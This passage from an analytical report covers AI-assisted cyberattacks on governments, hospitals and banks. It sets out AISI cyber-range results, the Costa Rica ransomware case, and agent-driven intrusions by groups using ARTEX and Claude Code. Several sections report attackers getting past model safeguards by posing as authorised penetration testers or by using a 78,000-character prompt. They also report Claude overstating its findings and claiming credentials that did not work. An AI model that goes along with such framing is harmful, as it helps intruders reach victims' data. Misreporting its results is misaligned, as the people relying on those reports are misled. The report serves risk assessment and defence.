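Companies that sell cloud services to the government must adopt matching rules by the same December date, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves them. States and towns do not have to follow the directive, but CISA encourages them to, AFCEA reports.

### Help for states and towns

A small town is unlikely to have its own experts in state-backed hacking, so it relies on someone else to scan its systems and warn it. In the United States, CISA does much of this work, but on 19 November 2026 it had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to figures cited at a Senate hearing and reported in MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026)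 reports that the losses included members of the teams that test agencies by imitating attackers.

CISA is hiring again. The White House said on 25 November that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to add over 400 more, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Even if they all arrive, the agency will be roughly 400 to 600 people short of its former size, depending on whether the hearing's figure already included the first 200. New staff also need security clearances, and about 250 recruits were waiting for theirs in September, according to Smalley (2026), *CISA head says agency must change quickly*.

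The administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut about 867 posts and $385 million from CISA, according to MeriTalk, although ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* puts the cut at around $700 million. Senator Elissa Slotkin said the proposal would cut the programmes that warn states and utilities about threats. She cited a case in July in which CISA identified a threat to water systems and briefed the states.

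MeriTalk's *Warner Wants Data on CISA Workforce Cuts, Regional Operations* reports that local support had already become less reliable by June, when five of CISA's ten regional directors were acting directors. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to restore federal funding for a centre that shares threat information with states and towns. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), an industry source said the cuts and uncertainty about CISA's future had made it harder for companies to know who to share threat information with.

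Michael LoSapio, the nominee to run the agency, told senators that more money doesn't necessarily mean more security. He has a point, and nobody has shown that the cuts led to a particular break-in. Warner asked CISA how many scans and other services it had provided to states each year since 2023 and how quickly it had responded, and those numbers would be much better evidence than a headcount.

### Costa Rica, 2022

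Costa Rica is the clearest example of hackers doing large-scale harm to a country's public administration. In mid-April 2022 the Conti ransomware gang attacked the finance ministry, which took its tax and customs systems offline. Conti demanded $10 million and later $20 million. The government refused to pay, and the gang published stolen files.

Taxpayers could not file online. Customs officers went back to paper, so goods piled up at the ports. Business groups estimated the losses at tens of millions of dollars a day, but they were asking for help at the time, so their figures may be high. The ministry's payroll system was down too, and some teachers received the wrong pay or none. Tax and customs systems came back in June, about two months after the attack.

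President Rodrigo Chaves said in May that the attacks had hit 27 institutions, nine of them seriously. The figure of nine is a better measure of the harm than the more commonly cited 27, because some of the other institutions lost only emails or had a web page altered.

Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he took office. The declaration let the government move money and sign contracts without the usual procedures, and brought in the commission that normally handles floods and earthquakes. These powers could speed up the purchase of new equipment and expert help but could not decrypt the servers, and the tax system was still down a month later.

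On 31 May another gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals and clinics. The fund shut down its digital health records, and staff worked on paper for weeks. Patients missed tens of thousands of appointments.

People carried out the Costa Rica attacks, before AI agents could do much of this work. The case therefore supports the fourth premise, that control can cause large-scale harm, but is not evidence for or against the second. The two gangs could cause widespread harm without taking over the whole state because one ministry handled taxes, customs and much of the payroll, and one fund held the health records. In a larger or more federal country, the same attacks would probably have affected a smaller share of the population.

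### Spies and saboteurs

Most intrusions by foreign states are meant for spying rather than disruption, because shutting down a ministry's network would end the spies' access and alert the victim. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid a back door in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by the American company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. The White House later said that the intruders went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. They could presumably have done a lot of damage, but there is no public sign that they tried. Bhakta describes a more recent case, in which Chinese state-linked hackers known as Salt Typhoon infiltrated American telecoms networks and gained access to the communications of presidential candidates.

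Governments have suffered hundreds of such break-ins, which are good evidence that intruders can get into well-funded networks and stay there. But they provide little evidence about how often anyone attempts a shutdown or whether it would work, because a spy can read a minister's email without learning how the benefits system makes its payments.

However, an intruder can keep hidden access to a network for years and use it later for sabotage. In February 2024, the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI said that a second Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had compromised communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies assessed that the group was positioning itself to disrupt these services in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. China denies the accusation.

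The agencies based their argument mainly on the choice of targets. A water company has few secrets that would interest a foreign government for five years, but an enemy could use control over its pumps. The intruders also took diagrams and documents about control equipment. Some victims were small organisations with limited security that served larger organisations or important sites. If the agencies are right, a state may have reason to target a small public utility even if it has little to offer an ordinary spy.

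This is an inference about intentions, and the agencies did not report that Volt Typhoon had shut anything down. The inference seems reasonable, although the same access would also be useful for planning or as a threat. An administrator who finds an intruder in a town's water system usually can't tell which purpose the access serves. In each case, it is sensible to remove the intruder and check that staff can run the pumps by hand.

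## What AI systems achieve in test networks

Hospitals, banks and public bodies leave many weaknesses unfixed for months. The second premise is that AI systems can find and use such weaknesses, and the third is that an intruder who gets into a network can take control of it. Researchers test both premises on targets built for the purpose, because letting an AI agent attack a working hospital would be irresponsible. Some researchers set short tasks, each with a weakness to find and use, and compare the results with the time a human expert would need. Others build cyber ranges, which are test networks where the agent has to carry out a whole sequence of steps.

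Much of the public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models, often before their release.

### Short tasks

In a typical short task, the agent has to break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, which proves that it succeeded. Before April 2025, no model could complete the tasks that AISI rates as expert level. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced a year later, succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

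AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is the time an expert would take, and the model may be faster or slower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so it would complete about four in five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

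2^(*t*/*d*)

In November 2025 AISI estimated *d* at 8 months, which makes the horizon 2.8 times as long each year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, which makes the horizon nearly six times as long each year. AISI calculates that figures from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The similar result makes it less likely that AISI's trend is peculiar to its own tasks.

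Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends in the spring of 2026. AISI can't say by how much, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted its limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI was unsure whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

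The human times are less certain than the models' scores. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, and it has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. If the estimates for those six are too high, the newest models' time horizons are too. The trend before Mythos Preview is more reliable, because the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

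The token limit makes the models look weaker than they are. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task to keep old and new models comparable. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

Even a perfect score on short tasks would not settle the third premise. *CyScenarioBench*, from the AI security company Irregular, describes models that write code or analyse a network well but fail when they have to order such tasks or recover from their own errors. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use short tasks to measure uplift and whole attacks to measure autonomy. On the short tasks, they found that models solved easy and medium problems quickly but consistently failed when a problem needed long-range planning, and rarely recovered if their first approach didn't work.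 For whole attacks, they expanded the PACEbench benchmark to 32 simulated environments, including 17 new and more complex scenarios, but they finished testing in January 2026, before the spring's jump.

### Whole attacks on simulated networks

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes another range, Cooling Tower, which involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Both ranges start with the attacker already inside the network, so they test the third premise more than the second.

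In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

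With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer version was stronger, because no model had finished that range before. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had got stuck on Cooling Tower's ordinary IT systems, so its failure was little evidence about whether AI can attack industrial equipment. Later models have gone further on The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the whole simulation, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

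The International AI Safety Report said in early 2026 that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks without people. Opus 4.6 getting halfway was consistent with that. Whether six successes in ten counts as "reliably" matters less when each attempt costs little.

### The arithmetic of long attacks

If an attack has *n* steps and an agent completes each one with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, it completes the whole attack with probability *pⁿ*. An agent with a 98% chance of completing each step would finish a 32-step attack about 52% of the time, while one with a 95% chance would finish it about 19% of the time.

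A model that completes all 32 steps in three out of ten attempts must succeed at about 96.3% of the individual steps, and one that completes them in six out of ten must succeed at about 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step doubles the rate of completing all 32. Steady improvement in small skills can therefore look like a sudden jump in results on a test network, which may partly explain what happened in the spring.

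The steps in a real attack aren't equally difficult, though. Cooling Tower was harder than The Last Ones despite having fewer steps. If an agent had a 98% chance of completing each of its seven steps, it would finish the range 87% of the time. A single step that a model can't do can stop an attack, however many others it can do, so the number of steps is a poor guide to how well a network would resist one.

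Repeated attempts help the attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

At a 30% success rate, five attempts give about an 83% chance of at least one success, provided that every attempt on every network has the same 30% chance, regardless of earlier failures. A model that always takes over three networks in ten and never the other seven also averages 30%, but its chance of taking over a randomly chosen network is still only 30% after five attempts.

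Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones look more like the first model, because it succeeded against the same network on some attempts and failed on others. Attempts can also build on each other. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes an AI model that used the progress a different model had already made, which saved time and money. Similarly, a hospital that only partly removes what one intruder left behind could make the next intruder's work easier.

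The difference between the two hypothetical models matters little to an attacker with many targets, but it matters a lot to a hospital that wants to know whether surviving one attack means it would survive the next.

### Getting in from outside

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tests from Fudan University in Shanghai that covers both breaking in and spreading to other machines. The break-in tests use 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. Some of these flaws were already known, some were unpublished, and the researchers planted the rest. For the spreading tests, the researchers built eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines, and the agent starts with a way in. Some of these networks have security software or honeypot decoys.

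The best of the six AI systems they tested was GPT-5.5 working through Codex.

| Task | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting web applications from outside | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Spreading through internal networks | 31.7% | 46.3% |

The web score of 16.1% corresponds to about 18 of the 110 vulnerabilities, which were spread over 15 applications. This score can understate the risk, because an intruder may need only one vulnerability in each application. But many web flaws expose a little data without giving access to the server, and the successes may have clustered in a few applications. The score measures how thoroughly an agent searches and is a poor estimate of how often it would get into a given website.

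The hints matter because attackers often have similar information. In the hardest version of the web tests, the agent receives only the application's address. In easier versions, it also learns which pages are vulnerable and what type of flaw each one has. For the internal networks, the hints can include a map and a list of known flaws. A public advisory gives an attacker some of the same information about any organisation that hasn't installed the fix, so for known vulnerabilities, the scores with hints are probably closer to what the agent could achieve in a real attack. GPT-5.5 seems to have failed on many web flaws because it didn't find the vulnerable page, since telling it where to look roughly doubled its score.

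The Fudan team concluded that AI systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". The agents missed hidden parts of websites, did well on one run and badly on the next, failed to complete long sequences and set off honeypots. But they also found some flaws that weren't part of the test, and changed their attacks to get past a machine's defences. GPT-5.5 could sometimes complete an attack, but not reliably. Its results here are consistent with its three completions in ten attempts on The Last Ones.

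In most of these tests, someone planted the weaknesses for the agent to find, which is a fair criticism. AISI has also tested several leading models on a replica of its own systems, with the same defences and detection as the originals. Every model found problems worth fixing. Finding a problem is much easier than taking over a network, but these were ordinary weaknesses in the systems of an organisation that specialises in security testing.

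### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted attack route. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate networks for office work, systems management and research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists protections that many hospitals lack, including encrypted or signed internal traffic, security software on the machines and a dedicated computer for administrators' work. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The agent's goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research network.

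The range took five months to design, build and secure, and AI systems solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated technical fault cut off one more GPT-6 Astra run.

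| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

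Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model never fails, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in 20. Still, the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck. That model could nearly finish The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy, so better security stopped a capable attacker but not a more capable one.

The Astra models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI gave them only the goal, and they formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. (The Jakarta Post's figure of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra is presumably its fastest run.) Both costs are far below the $5,000 to $10,000 that economists at the Bank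 for International Settlements estimated in July for a full attack with Mythos Preview, although their estimate may cover more of the attack.

Several things made the task easier. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. It had also switched off a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Most importantly, a configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models had no login credentials, but Mathur quotes AISI as saying that they started from "a position of assumed compromise". Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence for the third premise but much weaker evidence about whether AI systems can get into a network from outside. AISI plans to fix the error and test models from one starting position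 outside the network and one inside.

Unlike most real networks, the simulated one also did not use cloud services to check who was logging in. It had no real users, old systems or forgotten accounts. Those would probably have made it easier to break into. Peter Haigh, the National Cyber Security Centre's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it may have been more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation. But he said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British organisations' networks on their own.

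That seems about right for hospitals and councils. Hackney's attackers got in through a dormant account with a weak password, and Northmere General, the invented hospital, has a scanner it can't patch. An attacker wouldn't need to do original research to exploit either weakness. The tests provide much less evidence about whether an AI system could break into a large bank with tighter controls and a good security team.

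### What a live defender would change

The network in Zero Energy had automatic security software, but no staff to investigate warnings, disconnect machines or reset passwords. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had even less protection, and the agents were not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. RAND argues that future tests should include active defenders, partly because AI systems may soon solve all the ranges that lack them.

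Longer attacks also give defenders more chances to stop them. If each step has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that somebody acts on in time, an agent has only about a 19% chance of getting through 32 steps without being stopped. An agent that completes each step with 98% reliability would then succeed about 10% of the time, compared with 52% if there were no alarms.

Retries also help less when defenders can respond. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and after each failure there is a 50% chance that the defenders notice and shut the intruder out permanently. Five attempts then give a 46% chance of success, compared with 83% if the defenders never intervene. In the test networks, a failed attempt doesn't hurt the agent's later chances because the researchers reset everything. In a real network, staff may have changed the passwords by the next morning, or patched the flaw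 that the agent used to get in.

These percentages are invented, and the real ones could be better for either side. An agent told to avoid detection might make fewer suspicious moves than one with no reason to avoid it. AgentCyberRange gives a little evidence on this, since its agents triggered honeypots and left warning signs even in the networks with defences. But the test predates the Astra models, and Haigh said only that the Zero Energy results do not "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team".

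Many organisations have no team watching for intruders. A hospital with 25 beds may have nobody monitoring its network at 3 am, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run is short enough to start on a Friday evening and finish by Saturday morning. Even when staff see a genuine warning, they may dismiss it as a false alarm, as happened twice at the US Department of Homeland Security. For organisations like these, a test network with no defenders is less unrealistic than it sounds.

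Stopping a detected attack can also disrupt hospital care. The quick shutdown in New Mexico would presumably have stopped an AI agent well before 15 hours, but it closed the trauma centre.

### Larger budgets and cheaper models

The missing defenders make the models look more dangerous than they may be, but the limits on computing make them look less dangerous. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers from AISI, examines how scores change as models get more tokens. Its data include 71 short hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt and The Last Ones with up to 100 million. Higher token limits substantially improved performance on the cyber tests, and newer models generally reached higher scores with many tokens. A test with a low limit can therefore miss much of the progress from one model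 to the next.

AISI expects that models would get even further on The Last Ones with more than 100 million tokens, the limit in its tests. A criminal group that had already found a valuable target would have little reason to stop at that limit. In the cyber tests, the models learned whether they had completed the task, a small advantage that a real attacker's agent might lack, but they got no hints about partial progress.

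AISI also gives the models fairly simple tools. Better software around the model, or a person who steps in when it gets stuck, could improve the results. The Zero Energy tests did not measure how much a human attacker would gain from working with one of these models. AISI calls its findings on the Astra models "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' skill, but they might still do worse against a defended network.

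AISI disabled the Astra models' safeguards for Zero Energy, so the public versions would be less useful to a criminal. A criminal could instead use an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

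The gap was wider on the ranges than on the short tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

The open models were cheaper. A full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek, but the extra attempts would not help if the model got stuck at the same step every time.

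AISI cautioned that its July results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. But Haigh expects open-weight models with skills comparable to Astra's during 2027, according to Help Net Security. If he is right, anyone with the hardware will be able to run such a model while the hospitals and councils that need years to replace their old systems are still using most of them.

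## Real intrusions in which people directed AI agents

Real intrusions are better evidence of what attackers can do with AI than attacks on test networks are, but they are harder to study. Victims rarely publish their logs, and most public accounts come from companies that sell security products or AI models.

### The campaign Anthropic reported in 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that suspected Chinese state hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including banks and government agencies. The hackers broke into several, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here*, and the security company ZeroFox puts the number at four. They got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to be a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary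 by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and, by Anthropic's account, made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as whether to move from studying a network to attacking it. These decisions took little time, but the rest of the intrusion depended on them, so the people mattered more than their small share of the work implies. The estimate is more useful for judging how many attacks they could run. If it measures working time, a hacker who does only 10 to 20% of each intrusion can run five to ten in the time one used to take.

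The real saving was probably smaller, because Claude made things up and the hackers had to check what it told them. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work. If checking took another 10% of the original working time, the hackers could run only about three to five intrusions in the time one originally took.

Some outside researchers were sceptical of the report, partly because Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that other companies would need to look for the same attackers. The exact percentage remains in doubt because only Anthropic had the full record. But other companies have since found AI agents used in many more intrusions.

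For a few months the case looked like an exception. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) wrote in February that attackers were using AI to be more productive at reconnaissance, deception and writing malware. In March, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described attackers' use of agents as experimental and "not yet observed at scale". Arete's *Threat actor leverages AI to breach FortiGate devices* examined an attack on firewalls and concluded that AI could make attackers more efficient but not replace technical skill.

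### Taiwan, July 2026

In early July, attackers ran up to eight AI agents at once against government agencies in Taiwan. Over four days, the agents examined 21 systems, compromised at least 85 user accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The attack then spread to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Infobae's *Hackers vinculados al régimen chino usaron agentes de IA para vulnerar sistemas* (2026) attributes these figures to the Israeli company Dream, whose researchers found an archive of 1,395 of the attackers' files online. The researchers could not tell which model the agents used, but the attackers got past its safeguards by presenting the attack as an authorised test, much as the hackers had done with Claude.

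Dream's head of strategy called the attack autonomous from end to end. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the use of agents, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) quotes the ministry's description of a "hybrid approach" that combined agents with conventional hacking. The two accounts may differ because Dream had the agents' files, which wouldn't necessarily record what people did by other means. The ministry could also look at the victims' systems, so its description is probably more complete.

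### ARTEX

Many of the later cases involve ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing that was the subject of the FBI's notice of 13 November. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them. The user connects ARTEX to an outside model such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, because it has none of its own.

A developer called Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. They mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the FBI as saying these models were fairly cheap and had no observable guardrails when the user framed the work as penetration testing. An attacker using such a model may not need an elaborate deception.

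Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October because of the abuse, but copies and a commercial version remain available. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control pages exposed to the internet, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*. The count is a poor estimate of the number of attackers because some pages presumably belong to legitimate testers and many installations are not visible from outside.

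The users of the ARTEX AI framework now include state hackers. Microsoft has named six such groups, four linked to China and two to North Korea, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

### The South Korean banks

Between late September and early October, an attacker used ARTEX to steal customer data from several South Korean financial firms. CrowdStrike traced the campaign through files the attacker had left publicly accessible online, including records of conversations with AI tools. Infosecurity Magazine reports breaches affecting 25,000 people at Shinhan Bank and 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank, nearly all of the 67,000 in the FBI's notice.

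The attacker got into one bank through a service that let brokers check the progress of loan applications, and into another through a system that supported employees working on their phones. Banks don't keep their money in systems like these and may watch them less closely. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at finding such overlooked systems.

CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably one person in China. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) gives the attacker's age as 26. The attacker asked Claude to help find Korean groups on the messaging service Telegram that trade in stolen data. That might suggest a beginner, although an experienced thief from another country could have asked the same question. Either way, one person with rented models appears to have got into several firms in the best-defended of the three sectors, which counts as entry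 on the scale used here.

A second Korean case may be much larger. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that police arrested seven people over attacks, mostly using ARTEX, on more than 90 organisations and the theft of about 8.2 million records. iAfrica attributes this to the FBI's notice, but Infosecurity Magazine and NDTV Profit do not mention the case in their accounts of the notice, so the figures need confirmation.

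### ConnectWise and its customers

ConnectWise, an American company, sells software for managing other organisations' IT. Its Cloud Backup service has standing permission to enter customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. In October, attackers obtained the service's credentials and used them to try to sign in to customers' accounts. Microsoft attributes this supply-chain compromise to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation, according to Singh's *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (2026).

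The figure of 2,250 tenants refers to attempted sign-ins, though reports disagree about whether the attackers got in. A tenant is one customer's separate part of a cloud service. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of them. But Microsoft wrote in its own post that the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in" to them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*. The FBI also wrote of "attempted authentication" in a statement quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026).

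By 17 October the security company Huntress had seen sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 tenants, and the sign-ins had succeeded at more than 300, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. Microsoft cautioned that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean the attackers saw or took any data. In at least one tenant, though, they gained the highest administrator role. They also added new credentials valid until 2028. ConnectWise's chief executive warned that cutting off the compromised connections would not remove access that attackers had already set up inside a customer's systems.

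The most quoted figure for the attack's speed, 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, comes from a different part of the campaign. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports that between 10 and 14 October the group tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. All of its more than 151,000 attempts failed.

The sign-ins with stolen credentials were slower. One burst had just over 200 in a little under four minutes, or about one a second. They went through the customers in sorted order, which looked to Huntress like "a script working from a target list". Hackers had such scripts long before language models. The agents may have helped elsewhere, but AI may have been least necessary for this step, which reached the most victims. Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers stole the credentials.

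ConnectWise suspended Cloud Backup and two other services as a precaution. As in the New Mexico hospitals, the response to the intrusion caused an outage. The existing backups were unharmed, and ConnectWise planned to let customers start restoring data on 26 October.

### Vapor Panda

CrowdStrike has tracked a Chinese-linked spying group, which it calls Vapor Panda, since 2021. The group began using ARTEX on 17 October 2026 and, over the next 11 days, used a single ARTEX controller to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American defence and financial companies. Some attacks on South Korean foreign-policy organisations succeeded, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

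CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine organisations' networks and had installed a back door. It also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised. According to The Vanguard USA, that figure includes both confirmed intrusions and those CrowdStrike has moderate confidence succeeded.

| Campaign | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise | more than 2,250 | Customers whose accounts the attackers tried to enter |
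| ConnectWise | more than 300 | Customers where Huntress saw successful sign-ins |
| Vapor Panda | more than 200 | Organisations attacked |
| Vapor Panda | about 140 | Confirmed or moderately likely intrusions |
| Vapor Panda | 9 | Organisations with confirmed activity after the break-in |

The success rate could therefore be anywhere from about 4% to 70%. Nine successes is a minimum, because CrowdStrike can't examine every victim's network. But part of its evidence is transcripts recovered from the agents. If some of the other 131 cases rest mainly on those transcripts, they might include attempts that the model's output falsely recorded as successes, as Claude's output did in 2025.

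The transcripts also contain instructions in Chinese from a human operator, who stepped in at decision points. The agents could make considerable progress between these interventions. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* reports that at one pharmaceutical company, an agent combined two flaws to reach the cloud systems and worked its way up to an administrator's account. This is about the clearest support from a real network for the third premise, that entry can be turned into control.

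### Old keys in Greece

Another Vapor Panda intrusion depended on material supplied by the operator, who had a copy of a Greek government body's mail-server directory from 2022. The directory contained authentication keys that the organisation had probably not changed since. The agent used them to pose as an administrator and read people's email. In one employee's sent mail, it found the settings for the organisation's virtual private network (VPN). It then reached the internal network using those settings and a VPN key from the operator, which apparently came from an email leak in May 2024.

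The agent worked out how to use this material, and presumably found the VPN settings much faster than a person reading the mailboxes would have. But it did not have to discover a new flaw or obtain the keys. The organisation could have closed this route by replacing its keys at any point in four years, however capable the model was. Hackers may also have leaked files from other organisations that they never had time to go through, and agents could make those files useful again.

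### A telecom company and a hospital database

The best public evidence of an AI agent inside a hospital system comes from a case called Operation Snowball, which did not involve ARTEX. The attacker used a custom-built agent that ran on a DeepSeek Flash model. *दो हफ्ते तक टेलीकॉम में घुसा रहा AI एजेंट*, an article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, reports that the agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecoms company and 13 organisations that used its systems. Researchers found about 70 transcripts of the agent's work in a folder the attacker had left open online.

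The attacker got in through a flaw in Cisco's BroadWorks phone software. Cisco had published a fix in August, but CISA did not add the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities until 10 November, two days after the researchers went public. From there the agent reached the database of a hospital information system that still had its default password. The researchers say the database held very large numbers of patient, vaccination and appointment records. No independent party has verified the scale, and it is unclear how much data the attacker took.

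The operator gave short instructions and left the rest to the agent, which changed its approach when something blocked it. However, the intrusion took more preparation than those instructions suggest, because a person had built the framework around the model and written a prompt of about 78,000 characters to get past the model's safeguards. The account describes access to records but does not report any effect on patient care.

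### When people do the breaking in

In some cases, attackers used AI only after breaking in themselves. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, investigated attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America by people who used CyberStrikeAI, another open-source framework. Help Net Security reports that the attackers broke in manually through a compromised database server, spent about a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks.

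After the attackers installed the agent, it secured lasting access and examined the first machine within two minutes. It spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it moved to other machines, copied credentials from them and exported a database in under an hour. The attackers had administrators' accounts within three to four days of installing the agent.

The agent's recorded work took up only about six hours of those days. The attackers' server mostly restarted during office hours in China's time zone, so the agent may have been idle while its operators slept. If so, an attacker who let the agent work overnight could have finished much sooner.

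Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes a campaign with the opposite division of labour. An attacker called knaithe used an agent to study targets and look for weaknesses. The agent also tried to break in but could not get past login barriers. Knaithe then broke in by hand, using what the agent had found, and stole data. Someone who saw only the agent's record might have counted the attack as a failure.

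### Who did what

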